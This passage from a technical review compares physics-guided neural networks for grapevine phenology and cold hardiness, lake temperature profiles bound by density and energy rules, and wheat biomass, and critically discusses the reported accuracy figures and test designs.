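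Plain networks benefit even more from sharing data across cultivars. In *Multi-Task Learning for Sparsely-Labeled Time Series*, Saxena, Pesántez-Cabrera and colleagues (2026) predicted cold hardiness, the temperature at which half of a vine's dormant buds freeze, and compared their networks with the Ferguson model, a process-based model that Washington growers already use. Networks trained on one cultivar each had an average error of 2.69 °C and were less accurate than the Ferguson model on 20 of 21 cultivars. Networks trained on all cultivars together had an average error of 1.64 °C, slightly better than the Ferguson model's 1.75 °C. On eight cultivars with long records, the shared networks were more accurate with two to five seasons of a cultivar's data than a single-cultivar network was with all its seasons.

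If a new vineyard has few records, growers can also correct the hybrid during the season. Solow and colleagues trained a second network that takes the difference between a grower's observation and the hybrid's prediction as input, and adjusts the parameters for the following days. The network has no constant terms, so it makes no correction when the difference is zero. It cut the error by more than a quarter with one season of past data per cultivar, but the benefit shrank with more data.

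### Replacing only one curve

A smaller change to the process model can also work. *Hybrid Phenology Modeling for Predicting Temperature Effects on Tree Dormancy* (van Bree, Marcos and Athanasiadis, 2025) keeps most of a process model of cherry blossom and replaces a single function. Cherry trees need a period of cold before they can respond to warmth. Process models therefore add up chilling units until they reach a threshold, then add up heat units and predict bloom when those reach a second threshold. Modellers mostly agree on how to count heat but disagree about cold. One common model counts the hours between 0 and 7.2 °C, while another gives the most weight to hours near 6 °C.

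Van Bree and colleagues trained a small network to learn the chilling function, which turns a day's 24 hourly temperatures into a number between 0 and 1. The process model computes everything else. They replaced its threshold with a steep S-shaped curve, because a sudden jump is flat on both sides and gives training no direction in which to adjust the weights. Because neither chilling nor heat can be negative, the predicted growth stage can't move backwards.

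They tested it on bloom dates from Japan, Switzerland and South Korea in years held out of training. The hybrid's average error was 2.17 days in Japan, 5.36 in Switzerland and 4.86 in South Korea, compared with 3.07, 6.52 and 6.12 days for the best process-based model in each country. An LSTM beat the process-based models in Japan, where data were plentiful, but not in the other two countries. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers put a standard chilling function back into their differentiable model. The error in Japan rose to 3.17 days, so the learned function explained the improvement.

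They also had reason to be cautious about the learned function. When they changed the starting weights and the data split, training produced differently shaped chilling curves that predicted bloom about equally well. Some of this is the equifinality described earlier, since a bloom date reflects only the sum of many days' chilling and warmth. In Japan, the curves never fell to zero on warm days, although none of the standard models counts chilling above 12.5 °C. In Switzerland and South Korea, the network learned little more than a step function that counted chilling only below 15 °C.

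If the model counts mild days as chilling, then in a warmer climate it could predict that a tree has had enough cold after a winter that was too warm for it. The data couldn't correct this error, because they include no tree that failed to bloom. The hybrid can therefore predict stages in the right order while misrepresenting how temperature causes them.

Solow and colleagues adapted this design to grapes for comparison. They expected it to do worse than their own design because it uses only temperature and processes each day without regard to the days before.

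### Test errors on real vines

For each cultivar, Solow and colleagues kept two seasons out of training, and they repeated this five times with different seasons. The growth-stage errors below are RMSEs in days, summed over bud break, bloom and veraison, so an error of 7.63 days averages about two and a half days per stage. The process-based models are the degree-day model for growth stages and the Ferguson model for cold hardiness.

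| Model | Growth stages (days) | Cold hardiness (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with daily parameters | 7.63 | 1.21 |
| Plain network | 8.16 | 1.30 |
| Network with a penalty | 8.61 | 1.30 |
| Hybrid with a learned temperature response | 9.84 | 3.45 |
| Process-based model, refitted by gradient descent | 12.21 | 1.88 |
| Process-based model plus a network that corrects its errors | 15.01 | 1.49 |
| Process-based model, deployed version | 18.58 | 2.03 |

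Oregon State University's *Growing intelligence* reports that the hybrid improved on the deployed models by 60% for growth stages and 40% for cold hardiness. More than half of the improvement in growth stages, 6.4 of 11 days, came from refitting the same degree-day equations with a better method, without a neural network. The 2025 version of the paper also gives the degree-day model's error as 18.58 days, but describes that model as the team's own calibration, so the tool growers use may have a somewhat different error.

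The comparison with the plain network better shows the value of the biology. The hybrid was better by half a day over the three growth stages combined, a statistically significant but small difference. For cold hardiness, it was better by 0.09 °C, a gap that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18 in the 2025 version). Accuracy on familiar vineyards is therefore a weak reason to prefer the hybrid. In a Washington State thesis, *Modeling the tracking and prediction of grape phenology using machine learning*, Balcarcel likewise found that a recurrent network without a process model beat degree-day models on all three stages.

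The penalty made the growth-stage predictions slightly worse. Half of the loss measured the distance between the network's output and that of the degree-day model with fixed parameters, which was often wrong by several days. Training therefore pulled the network towards an inaccurate model as well as towards the real observations. The penalty did not directly forbid reversals, and a brief predicted return to bud break would add a little to it, as it would to the ordinary loss.

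The correcting network did even worse on growth stages, with an error of 15.01 days against 12.21 for the refitted degree-day model alone. Its starting point was poor. The design also doesn't keep the stages in order, because the network can move a valid stage forward or back by any amount.

### Vermont, California and Oregon

The most striking evidence for the hybrid comes from a test of extrapolation, in which the researchers trained the models on data for Washington State and tested them on three other states. The table shows the errors in days, again over three growth stages.

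| Model | Washington | Vermont | California | Oregon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid with daily parameters | 5.9 | 8.8 | 30.4 | 17.7 |
| Plain network | 6.1 | 96.2 | 120 | 78.0 |
| Network with a penalty | 5.3 | 60.5 | 59.8 | 58.4 |
| Hybrid with a learned temperature response | 6.4 | 97.3 | 118 | 83.0 |

The four models performed about equally well in Washington, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the difference between them. Elsewhere, the plain network's errors added up to months.

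However, these vines were simulated. The researchers ran the degree-day model on historical weather for all four states and used its output as the truth. The hybrid contains the same model, so it started with the correct equations and only had to find suitable parameters. Real vines don't follow the degree-day model exactly, as its errors in Washington show. The test demonstrates that correct equations help a network extrapolate, but not how much approximately correct ones help.

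Even with this advantage, the hybrid's error in California was 30.4 days, five times its error in Washington, though the paper calls the increase marginal. The process model can't be the cause, because the version that generated the data would have made no errors. The network must have produced unsuitable parameters for weather it had not seen. The flexibility that improves the hybrid's predictions in the region where it was trained can therefore worsen them elsewhere. The table omits the most useful comparison, a degree-day model with fixed parameters fitted to the Washington data.

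The hybrid with a learned temperature response did no better than the plain network, although it too contains most of the degree-day model. Its network replaced the part that turns temperature into heat, which has to work in a new climate. Keeping the stages in order did not prevent errors of three or four months.

The simulated test for cold hardiness gave a similar result in Vermont and California, where the plain network's error was about 6 °C, compared with 0.76 and 1.37 °C for the hybrid. In Oregon the two models' errors were nearly equal, at 3.73 and 3.59 °C.

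The results differ on real measurements. *Cross-Regional Grapevine Cold Hardiness Prediction via Learned Multimodal Latent Representations* (Solow, Pesantez-Cabrera and colleagues, 2026), by the same team, trained cold-hardiness models on vineyards in two Canadian regions, British Columbia's Okanagan Valley and Ontario's Niagara Peninsula, and tested them in Washington, New York, Nova Scotia and Michigan. The models had no learned numbers for the new regions, so the team wrote short descriptions of the climate, soils and cultivars and trained a small network to turn the text into substitute numbers.

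With these descriptions, the plain network had errors of 1.80, 1.74, 1.58 and 2.63 °C in the four regions. The hybrid's errors were slightly higher, at 1.89, 1.85, 1.75 and 2.76 °C. Without the descriptions, the hybrid was better in Nova Scotia and Michigan and worse in the other two. Both kinds of model beat the Ferguson model, which had errors of 2.7 to 3.3 °C when the researchers applied it to the new regions without recalibrating it. The researchers conclude that, once a model has enough information about a region, the process-based part adds little accuracy. The hybrid's large advantage in the simulations did not carry over to real vines in this experiment, though the experiment covers cold hardiness and not growth stages, and its training data were more varied than those in the simulated test.

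### Counting unrealistic predictions

Solow and colleagues use example plots to show that the hybrid predicts growth stages realistically. In one season, the plain network's predicted stages run backwards and the hybrid's do not, but the paper doesn't report how often either model makes this error. Counting reversals in the hybrid would mainly test whether the program works as designed, while counting them in the plain network would show how serious the problem is. A reversal in one season out of a hundred would be a nuisance, but one in three would make the forecasts hard to use.

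In the cross-regional study, the team did count unrealistic predictions of cold hardiness, using two definitions they had worked out with viticulture experts. In the first, the vine never loses its winter hardiness in spring, so the predicted lethal temperature stays below a known level of −10 or −5 °C, depending on the cultivar. In the second, the vine becomes hardier again late in spring even though the weather is warming. Either error could make a vine seem hardier than it is, so a grower deciding whether to run wind machines or heaters on a frosty night may leave it unprotected.

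Across all cultivars, 6.2% of the plain network's predictions were unrealistic by these criteria, compared with 1.9% of the hybrid's. In new regions, the rate rose more for the plain network than for the hybrid.

The hybrid's rate is not zero, probably because cold hardiness, unlike a growth stage, can both rise and fall. Buds gain hardiness in cold weather and lose it in warm weather, so the Ferguson model has to allow changes in both directions. It limits how hardiness can change but does not rule out every unrealistic curve, especially when a network adjusts its parameters daily.

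When the researchers trained both models on all six regions, the hybrid was slightly less accurate than the plain network in five of them, with errors 0.01 to 0.11 °C higher. They still chose the hybrid for growers, citing its more realistic predictions as one reason.

### On AgWeatherNet

Growers can already use these models on AgWeatherNet, Washington State University's network of weather stations, which has more than 26,000 registered growers. Its existing Grape Stages tool covers 17 cultivars at 177 stations in Washington and northern Oregon, according to Good Fruit Grower's *New model forecasts grapevine bud break, bloom and veraison*. Solow and colleagues added their growth-stage hybrid for the 2026 season. The website shows the hybrid's forecast for a chosen station and cultivar next to a degree-day model's, so growers can see where the two disagree. The team monitors the output and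 posts advice when rare weather leads to unexpected predictions. The cold-hardiness hybrid followed for the winter of 2026–27.

Neither paper reports how the deployed forecasts compared with what growers saw in their vineyards. The growth-stage paper appeared in March 2026, before most of the season its forecasts were meant for, and the cold-hardiness paper in August, before the winter. In a 2022–23 trial, selected growers tried the plain cold-hardiness networks on AgWeatherNet, but Saxena and colleagues were still analysing the feedback when they wrote their 2026 paper.

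## Lake temperatures that put dense water above light water

Water in a lake must be at least as dense as the water above it, because denser water sinks. The density of fresh water depends mainly on its temperature, so researchers can check a neural network's temperature predictions against this rule. Plain networks often break it. Researchers first tried to prevent this with a penalty in the training loss, and later with a network whose structure enforces the rule.

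### Why density cannot fall with depth

In summer the sun warms the upper water, which expands and floats on the colder water below. The boundary between them hampers mixing, so little oxygen from the air reaches the bottom. If cooling makes the upper water denser than the water beneath, it sinks and the two mix. A daily temperature profile from surface to bottom should therefore not imply that density falls with depth.

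Water is densest at about 4 °C. A standard formula gives its density ρ, in kilograms per cubic metre, at a temperature of T °C:

$$\rho(T) = 1000\left(1 - \frac{(T+288.9414)(T-3.9863)^2}{508929.2\,(T+68.12963)}\right)$$

The squared factor is zero at 3.9863 °C and grows in both directions, so colder water and warmer water are both lighter. Above 4 °C, the density rule therefore means that temperature must not rise with depth. Below 4 °C, it must not fall, which is why the coldest water in a frozen lake lies just under the ice. (Salt also makes water denser, so the formula does not work for salty lakes.)

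Suppose a network predicts 14.0 °C at 10 m and 14.5 °C at 11 m. The formula gives densities of 999.27 and 999.20 kg per cubic metre, so the deeper water is lighter by about 0.07 kg per cubic metre. That is less than one part in ten thousand, but it matters in a lake. *Physics-Guided Foundation Model for Scientific Discovery* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) treats a lake as stratified (separated into layers) only if the bottom water is denser than the surface water by more than 0.05 kg per cubic metre. The network has predicted a larger difference than that within a single metre, with the denser water on top.

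Ordinary errors can also produce a half-degree inversion. If the true temperatures are 14.3 °C at the upper depth and 14.1 °C at the lower, predictions of 14.0 and 14.5 °C miss by 0.3 and 0.4 °C, which is less than the average error of any model in this section. Predictions of 14.6 and 13.7 °C would have the right order but the same squared error.

### A penalty that needs no measurements

*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) covers two lakes, Mille Lacs in Minnesota and Mendota in Wisconsin. Its network had three layers of 12 units and predicted the temperature at one depth on one day from 11 inputs, including the depth, the date, sunshine, air temperature and wind. The network computed each depth separately, so its prediction at 10 m did not constrain its prediction at 11 m.

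The researchers made two changes. They gave the network an extra input, the temperature simulated by the General Lake Model (GLM), a process-based model of how sunlight heats a lake, how its layers mix and how it loses heat to the air. They also added a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{Loss} = \text{MSE} + \lambda_1\lVert W\rVert_1 + \lambda_2\lVert W\rVert_2 + \frac{\lambda_{PHY}}{N}\sum_{t}\sum_{j}\max\big(0,\ \hat{\rho}_{j,t}-\hat{\rho}_{j+1,t}\big)$$

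The first term is the mean squared error (MSE) over the measurements, and the next two are standard terms that discourage large weights W. The double sum is the penalty. It runs over a grid of days t and depths j, using densities $\hat{\rho}$ calculated from the predicted temperatures with the density formula. For each pair of neighbouring depths, if the shallower water is denser, which is a violation, it adds the difference in density. Dividing by N, the total number of pairs over all days, gives the average per pair.

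The pair at 14.0 and 14.5 °C adds 0.07 to the sum. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the prediction at 10 m or lowering the one at 11 m, and the penalty disappears once the two densities are equal. A network that predicted 10 °C at every depth all year would have no penalty, so measurements are still needed to make the predictions accurate.

Because the penalty is measured in units of density, its size for a given temperature error depends on how warm the water is. For an inversion of half a degree, the penalty is about 0.13 kg/m³ at 25 °C but only 0.002 kg/m³ just above 4 °C, so it is weakest in cold, deep water.

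The penalty only compares predictions with one another, so unlike the squared error, it can be applied on days and at depths where nobody measured the temperature. Karpatne and colleagues trained with 3,000 measurements from each lake, but they applied the penalty at every half metre of depth on 13,058 days, or about 300,000 points in Mille Lacs and 660,000 in Mendota. They set its weight $\lambda_{PHY}$, without tuning it, to the standard deviation of the squared temperatures divided by that of the densities, to account for their different scales.

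### Accuracy and order on Mille Lacs and Mendota

The researchers tested on measurements from the middle of the record and trained on the years before and after. They also calibrated GLM on the same 3,000 measurements and trained each network 50 times from different starting weights.

On Mille Lacs, the plain network had a lower RMSE than GLM (1.18 °C versus 1.69 °C), but it broke the density rule on about 73% of days. Adding the simulated temperature as an input made the network more accurate, but it still broke the rule on about 72% of days. Adding the penalty as well reduced the RMSE to 0.73 °C and almost eliminated the violations.

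GLM itself almost never breaks the rule, but its simulated temperatures did not help with the order because the network could correct them by a different amount at each depth. If GLM simulates 13.9 °C at 10 m and 13.7 °C at 11 m, and the network adds 0.1 and 0.8 °C, the result is 14.0 and 14.5 °C again.

On Lake Mendota, GLM had an RMSE of 2.77 °C and the plain network 2.07 °C. Adding the simulated input lowered the network's error by 0.14 °C, and adding the penalty lowered it by another 0.14 °C, to 1.79 °C. The penalty can improve accuracy because it rules out impossible profiles at depths without measurements. On one October day in Mille Lacs, the network without the penalty came close to all three measured values, but its predicted density started to fall with depth below 6 m, where there were no measurements.

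When trained on fewer than about 1,500 measurements from Mille Lacs, the plain network was less accurate than GLM. The penalty helped most at 1,250 and 1,500 measurements. At 800, it no longer improved the accuracy of the network with the simulated input, but it still kept denser water below lighter water in the predictions.

The 73% figure is easy to misread because a single inversion between any two neighbouring depths makes the whole day inconsistent. Mille Lacs has about 23 grid depths a day, or 22 neighbouring pairs. If violations were independent, a 6% chance of one in each pair would make 74% of days inconsistent. Some violations are probably tiny as well. When a lake mixes in autumn, its temperature is nearly the same at all depths, so a very small error in the wrong direction counts as a violation.

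### Scoring consistency on the training grid

Karpatne and colleagues calculated the violation rate on the same grid of unlabelled points they had used for the penalty, which covered the whole record, including the test years. The near-zero rate therefore shows that training reduced the penalty where it applied, but not that the network would obey the rule on days outside the grid.

This matters more for forecasting than for reconstructing past lake temperatures. Someone reconstructing the past already knows the weather for every day of interest and can put all of those days in the grid, but a forecaster's network has to handle weather that hasn't happened yet.

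The accuracy results are more independent, because training did not use the measurements from the test years. But the penalty used the weather from those years during training, so the model was not quite tested on unseen conditions.

### Switching off parts of the network

Lake managers often want to know how uncertain a prediction is. Monte Carlo dropout is one way to estimate this with relatively little computation. It repeats the prediction many times, switching off a random selection of the network's units each time. If the resulting predictions, or samples, differ widely, the uncertainty is high.

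Dropout can undo the effect of the penalty. Suppose a trained network predicts 14.0 °C at 10 m and 13.9 °C at 11 m, and one of its units lowers the prediction at 11 m by 0.3 °C. If dropout removes that unit, the prediction at 11 m rises to 14.2 °C, which puts denser water above lighter water. This can happen because the penalty affects the weights during training, but nothing enforces the density rule afterwards.

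Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, tested this on Lake Mendota and on Falling Creek Reservoir, a small reservoir in Virginia. They drew 100 samples for each prediction, switching off each unit with a 20% chance each time. They compared a plain LSTM, an LSTM with the density penalty and an LSTM with a new structure. All three also took GLM's simulated temperatures as an input. The table gives the share of neighbouring depth pairs in the samples that had denser water on top, and the RMSE of the samples' average.

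| Network | Mendota: wrong order | Mendota: RMSE (°C) | Falling Creek: wrong order | Falling Creek: RMSE (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 32% | 1.63 | 28% | 2.27 |
| LSTM with penalty | 34% | 1.62 | 27% | 2.12 |
| LSTM with new structure | 1% | 1.63 | 0% | 1.88 |

With dropout on, the penalty made practically no difference to the density order. Daw and colleagues conclude that the randomness made the network unlearn the rule. But their tables contain no results with dropout off, so the penalty may not have worked well in this network even without dropout. The dropout was also more disruptive than its 20% rate suggests, because some layers had only five units and would lose at least one about two-thirds of the time.

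These percentages are not comparable with the 73% for Mille Lacs, because Daw and colleagues counted pairs of depths instead of whole days. They ignored density differences below 0.00001 kg per cubic metre. At 14 °C that is a temperature difference of less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, so the counts include inversions too small for a lake thermometer to detect.

### A network that can only add density

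An LSTM usually reads a series of days. The one that Daw and colleagues designed reads a series of depths, starting at the surface, and predicts the density at each depth from the one above:

$$\hat{Z}_d = \hat{Z}_{d-1} + \delta_d, \qquad \delta_d = \text{ReLU}(\ldots) \ge 0$$

Here $\hat{Z}_d$ is the density at depth d, and δ is an increment that the network computes from the weather, the depth and its memory state from the depths above. If the density at the surface is 998.9 and the next three increments are 0.1, 0 and 0.3, the densities below are 999.0, 999.0 and 999.3. Dropout might change the increments to 0.2, 0.05 and 0, but it can't make any of them negative. This hard constraint holds for any weights.

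The constraint covers only density, so the network still has to convert density into temperature. The formula alone can't do this, because most densities correspond to two temperatures, one on each side of 4 °C. For example, water at 0 °C is as dense as water at about 8.1 °C. Daw and colleagues therefore trained a few more layers to compute temperature from density and the other inputs.

Those layers don't have to follow the formula. The network could predict densities of 999.20 and 999.27 in the right order and still convert them to 14.0 °C above 14.5 °C. This probably explains the remaining 1% of violations on Mendota, since the researchers checked the order using the final temperatures.

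The designers could have closed this gap by having the program solve the formula for both temperatures and using the network to select one. Both temperatures would have the density that the network had computed, so the order of densities would be preserved. The program would also have to cap the density at its maximum, which occurs at 4 °C, because no temperature corresponds to a higher value.

The new structure did not improve the averaged predictions on Mendota, but on Falling Creek Reservoir it reduced the RMSE from 2.27 to 1.88 °C. Falling Creek had fewer measurements, about 7,600 compared with 35,000, and a built-in rule can make up for more missing information when data are scarce. The RMSE of individual samples fell on both lakes, from 2.25 to 2.09 °C on Mendota and from 2.96 to 2.19 °C on Falling Creek.

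On Mendota, the plain and penalised LSTMs were slightly overconfident, so true temperatures fell outside their predicted ranges somewhat too often, while the new structure's ranges were slightly too wide. On the autumn day that Daw and colleagues plot, the measurements below 10 m fell outside the ranges of the plain and penalised LSTMs but inside the range of the new structure, which widened with depth. The researchers consider this widening sensible because water clarity affects how fast the bottom warms, and the network had no data on clarity.

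*Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) applies the same idea outside lake modeling, to an exposure score that must be monotone. The reason is again that a rule built into the model's structure still holds under dropout.

### Heat that comes from nowhere

A lake can obey the density rule every day and still warm up without a source of heat. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2018), in *Physics Guided RNNs for Modeling Dynamical Systems*, added a second penalty for this to an LSTM that predicts the temperatures of Lake Mendota over time. The heat stored in the lake, U, is the sum over all depths of temperature times the mass and heat capacity of the water. Its change from one day to the next has to match the heat that enters minus the heat that leaves:

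$$\Delta U_t = F_t = 0.93\,R_{SW} + 0.97\,R_{LW} - R_{out} - E - H$$

$R_{SW}$ is sunlight and $R_{LW}$ is the heat radiation from the atmosphere, of which the surface reflects 7% and 3%. The lake loses heat by its own radiation ($R_{out}$), by evaporation (E) and by warming the air (H). The program calculates the gains from the weather data and the losses from the weather and the network's predicted surface temperature, so this penalty needs no measurements of the lake either:

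$$\mathcal{L}_{EC} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\text{ReLU}\big(|\Delta U_t - F_t| - \tau\big)$$

The sum covers the T days without ice. The tolerance τ is necessary because the budget leaves out small flows, such as heat from the sediment and from streams. Jia and colleagues set τ to 24 watts per square metre, the largest daily mismatch in GLM.

For example, suppose a network predicts that a lake 10 m deep with vertical sides warms by 0.2 °C throughout in a day. That warming requires about 97 watts per square metre. If the net heat gain is only 50 watts per square metre, the other 47 have no source, and the penalty counts the 23 that exceed the tolerance of 24.

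With the heat-budget penalty, the predicted heat storage followed the heat flows much more closely, though less closely than in the General Lake Model (GLM). A stronger penalty would have narrowed the gap but not necessarily improved the forecast, because the heat budget is approximate. Accuracy rose as the researchers increased the penalty's weight from 0 to 0.02, and fell at very large weights. The density penalty also increased the error sharply when its weight exceeded 3,000.

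The energy penalty did not keep denser water below lighter water. Swapping the temperatures at 10 and 11 m barely changes the lake's total heat, so checking the energy budget doesn't reveal an inversion. When Jia and colleagues also added the density penalty, the share of neighbouring depth pairs with denser water on top fell to 0.2%.

### What the simulations added

Few lakes have as much data as Mendota. Jia, Willard and colleagues (2020) report in *Physics-Guided Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* that fewer than 5% of the lakes the US Geological Survey studies have ten or more days of temperature measurements. They therefore also pre-trained their LSTM on temperatures simulated by GLM, then fine-tuned it on measured ones.

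The table shows the RMSE in °C from the 2018 paper, with and without each addition, for different shares of the 8,037 training measurements.

| LSTM | 2% of measurements | 20% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2.31 | 1.53 | 1.49 |
| With energy penalty | 2.16 | 1.48 | 1.47 |
| Pre-trained on simulations | 1.65 | 1.42 | 1.39 |
| Pre-trained, with energy penalty | 1.59 | 1.41 | 1.38 |

The simulations accounted for most of the improvement. With about 160 measurements, pre-training reduced the error by 0.66 °C, while the energy penalty reduced it by 0.15 °C. With all the data, the penalty reduced the error by only 0.02 °C, much less than the variation between repeated runs. GLM used generic settings for these simulations, and its own error was 2.95 °C, so the network learned something useful about how lakes respond to the weather even from poor simulations.

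The comparison with GLM depends on how well GLM is calibrated. In 2018 the researchers reported an error of 2.25 °C for GLM calibrated on all the training data, and the LSTM with the energy penalty beat this with 2% of the data. In the 2020 paper, better calibration reduced GLM's error to 1.84 °C on the same test years, and the LSTM with the energy penalty needed 20% of the data to beat GLM unless it was pre-trained. The calibrated GLM was more accurate than even the pre-trained network in the top 6 m and in winter.

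Jia and colleagues then pre-trained the network on simulations with the wrong weather, lake shape or water clarity. With weather from Florida, its error on Mendota was 9.1 °C before fine-tuning and 1.76 °C after fine-tuning on 2% of the measurements, compared with 2.15 °C without pre-training. Simulations of a lake shaped like a barrel, or with much murkier water, worked almost as well as those of a more realistic lake. A lake shaped like a martini glass was too different to help, and the error after the same fine-tuning was 2.22 °C, slightly worse than without pre-training.

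These tests share a weakness with the Mille Lacs experiment. The researchers withheld the real water temperatures of the test years, but the network had already trained on the weather of those years through the simulations and, in the 2020 paper, through the energy penalty as well.

### A foundation model for lakes

A foundation model is a large model that researchers train on varied data and then adapt to particular tasks. Yu and colleagues built one for lake temperature and dissolved oxygen, and tested it on 117 lakes in the American Midwest. They trained it in two stages:

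1. In pre-training, the network learned to reproduce the output of GLM and of a process-based oxygen model. It had 47 inputs describing the weather, the lake and its surroundings. Meanwhile a search procedure looked for useful ways to combine pairs of inputs, such as adding or multiplying them. It randomly changed combinations that contributed little and merged the best ones from several candidate models.
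2. In fine-tuning, the network learned from real measurements for each lake and task. The loss included the energy penalty and a similar one for oxygen, which compares the change in dissolved oxygen with the amounts that the air, living things and the sediment add or remove. The oxygen model also received the network's own predicted temperatures.

The table shows the temperature errors (RMSE in °C) with parts of the design left out.

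| Model | Summer | Fall to spring |
|---|---|---|
| GLM | 2.80 | 1.62 |
| Plain LSTM | 3.84 | 3.93 |
| Penalties, no pre-training | 3.58 | 3.04 |
| LSTM with ordinary pre-training | 2.25 | 1.78 |
| Pre-training with search, no penalties | 2.00 | 1.58 |
| Full model | 1.95 | 1.37 |

Pre-training again accounted for most of the improvement in accuracy. Without it, the network was less accurate than GLM even with the penalties. Adding the penalties to the pre-trained network reduced its error by only 0.05 °C in summer, which is within the variation between runs, and by 0.21 °C from fall to spring. For oxygen, the full model had errors about 9% lower than the process-based model. Using the predicted temperatures in the oxygen model made hardly any difference.

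The plain LSTM was a weak baseline. *PIER* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested models on 356 lakes in the same region. An LSTM trained only on measurements beat GLM on temperature in every season. Its summer error was 1.50 °C in the surface layer and 1.85 °C in the deep layer, compared with 1.63 and 2.78 °C for GLM. The lakes and layers differ between the studies, so the figures are not directly comparable, but they suggest that a better-trained LSTM would have narrowed the foundation model's lead.

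Simulations still helped in the later study, where Luo and colleagues used GLM's heat flows to find records from other lakes that responded to heat in the same way as the lake of interest. Fine-tuning the LSTM on those records reduced its summer errors to 1.25 and 1.70 °C. Choosing similar records without simulated data slightly improved the temperature predictions but made the oxygen predictions worse.

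Yu and colleagues' model had smaller energy and oxygen mismatches than the other networks, but its penalties covered those same two budgets. It has no density penalty, and on Mendota the energy penalty alone had left many inversions. The paper therefore provides little evidence on whether the model puts dense water above light water.

In *LakeFM*, Neog, Fatemi and colleagues (2026) trained a foundation model on simulated lakes and on measurements from 15 real ones, without any physical penalty. They then counted inversions, where the predicted summer temperature rose with depth, on 100 simulated lakes not used in training. On a large majority of these lakes, LakeFM predicted inversions less often than Chronos 2, a general-purpose forecasting model. When trained without simulations, LakeFM was much less accurate on real lakes not used in training.

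A model can therefore learn much of the correct density order from examples that already follow it. But the low inversion rate was measured on simulated lakes, and most of LakeFM's training data is also simulated, so the rate may partly reflect how well the model copies a simulator. Real measurements are noisier and have more gaps, so counting inversions on real lakes would be a harder test.

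## Wheat biomass and a growth equation in the training loss

The density rule for lakes ranks depths by water density but does not give the temperature at any of them. Crop models also contain equations that give amounts, such as how much dry matter a field gains in a day. In *AgriPINN*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) added such an equation to the training loss of a network that predicts the above-ground biomass (the dry weight of the plants above the soil) of wheat and maize.

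### One day of growth

The equation comes from LINTUL5, a process-based crop model. It multiplies the light that the canopy absorbs by the efficiency of turning light into dry matter, and then by a factor for water stress:

$$\Delta B = \text{RUE}\cdot \text{PAR}\cdot\left(1-e^{-k\cdot \text{LAI}}\right)\cdot F_W$$

ΔB is the day's gain in biomass. PAR is photosynthetically active radiation, the part of sunlight that plants can use, and RUE is the radiation-use efficiency, in grams of dry matter per megajoule (MJ) of absorbed light. The term in brackets is the canopy formula from the first section, where LAI is the leaf area index. The stress factor $F_W$ is 1 when the crop has enough water and 0 when drought stops growth.

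Suppose a square metre of wheat receives 10 MJ of usable light. With a leaf area index of 3 and k = 0.6, it absorbs 8.35 MJ. At 3 grams of biomass per MJ, that would produce 25 grams, which a stress factor of 0.5 reduces to 12.5 grams, or 0.125 tonnes per hectare. Raising k to 0.65, the value that *Unsupervised Plot-Scale LAI Phenotyping via UAV-Based Imaging, Modelling, and Machine Learning* uses for wheat, increases the gain only to 12.9 grams.

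### From weather to a mismatch in growth

AgriPINN works as follows:

1. The network reads the sunshine, temperature and rainfall for a place and day, along with soil properties, fertiliser and irrigation.
2. Three convolutional layers, which slide small sets of weights along the inputs to pick out local patterns, feed a final layer. It outputs the biomass and four hidden quantities: PAR, LAI, RUE and $F_W$. They are hidden because training uses no measurements of them.
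3. The program works out the day's growth in two ways. It subtracts the biomass predicted for one day from that for the next, and it multiplies the hidden quantities together as in the equation. The difference between the two results is the residual.
4. The loss is the mean squared error in biomass plus λ times the mean squared residual.

If the network predicts 8.0 tonnes per hectare today and 8.2 tomorrow, the predicted growth is 0.2 tonnes per hectare. With the hidden quantities from the example above, the equation gives 0.125, so the residual is 0.075. Training can reduce the residual by changing the predicted biomass or the hidden quantities.

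The lake penalty was zero for every profile with the densities in the right order, whereas this penalty is zero only if the two growth figures agree exactly. It therefore acts against too much growth as well as too little. It is less strict than it looks, though, because the network supplies both figures. A network that predicted no growth and total drought every day would have no penalty.

The limits on the hidden quantities therefore determine how much the equation rules out. If RUE can be at most 3 grams per MJ and the day brings 10 MJ, any growth between 0 and 30 grams fits some combination of leaf area and stress. With limits like these, the equation acts much like a lower and upper bound on growth. Shi and colleagues describe the hidden quantities as bounded but don't explain how the network enforces the bounds. The network even outputs its own value for PAR, which the program could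 calculate closely from the sunshine data.

### Simulated regions and measured plots

The biomass targets came from two sources. For pre-training, the researchers used 24,375 samples covering 397 German regions from 1951 to 2015. The biomass values in these samples are output from SIMPLACE, the modelling framework in which LINTUL5 runs, although the abstract describes the samples as historical data. The network therefore learned from simulated crops whose growth already followed much the same equation as the penalty.

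The researchers split these samples at random into 80% for training and 20% for validation, keeping the same mix of crops and years in both. A region could be in the validation set while its neighbour, with almost the same weather that year, was in the training set. This split therefore tests interpolation and gives little evidence of performance in unfamiliar conditions.

The paper compared AgriPINN with three larger published networks: SLTF, ConvLSTM-ViT and CNN-Transformer. On simulated wheat, AgriPINN had an RMSE of 1.42 tonnes per hectare. SLTF came closest, with 1.43 in one of the paper's tables and 1.56 in another. AgriPINN's average absolute error was 0.21 tonnes per hectare, which is hard to reconcile with an RMSE nearly seven times as large. Both figures would be possible if about 2% of the predictions were wrong by nearly 10 tonnes per hectare and the rest were exact.

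For fine-tuning, the researchers used data from real crops at a field site in Selhausen, western Germany. Nguyen, Lopez and colleagues (2024) published the data in *Multi-year aboveground data of minirhizotron facilities in Selhausen*. The trials covered wheat in 2016 and maize in 2017 and 2018. Some plots received only rain, others were irrigated, and shelters kept the rain off the rest. The table gives the errors for wheat in tonnes per hectare.

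| Model | Sheltered | Rainfed | Irrigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINTUL5 | 1.92 | 4.40 | 3.06 |
| ConvLSTM-ViT | 2.06 | 6.82 | 5.88 |
| SLTF | 4.47 | 9.39 | 8.85 |
| CNN-Transformer | 4.61 | 9.45 | 8.53 |
| Small convolutional network, no penalty | 6.74 | 5.32 | 6.85 |
| The same network with the penalty (AgriPINN) | 1.83 | 2.25 | 2.03 |
| ResNet-18, no penalty | 2.17 | 2.03 | 2.56 |
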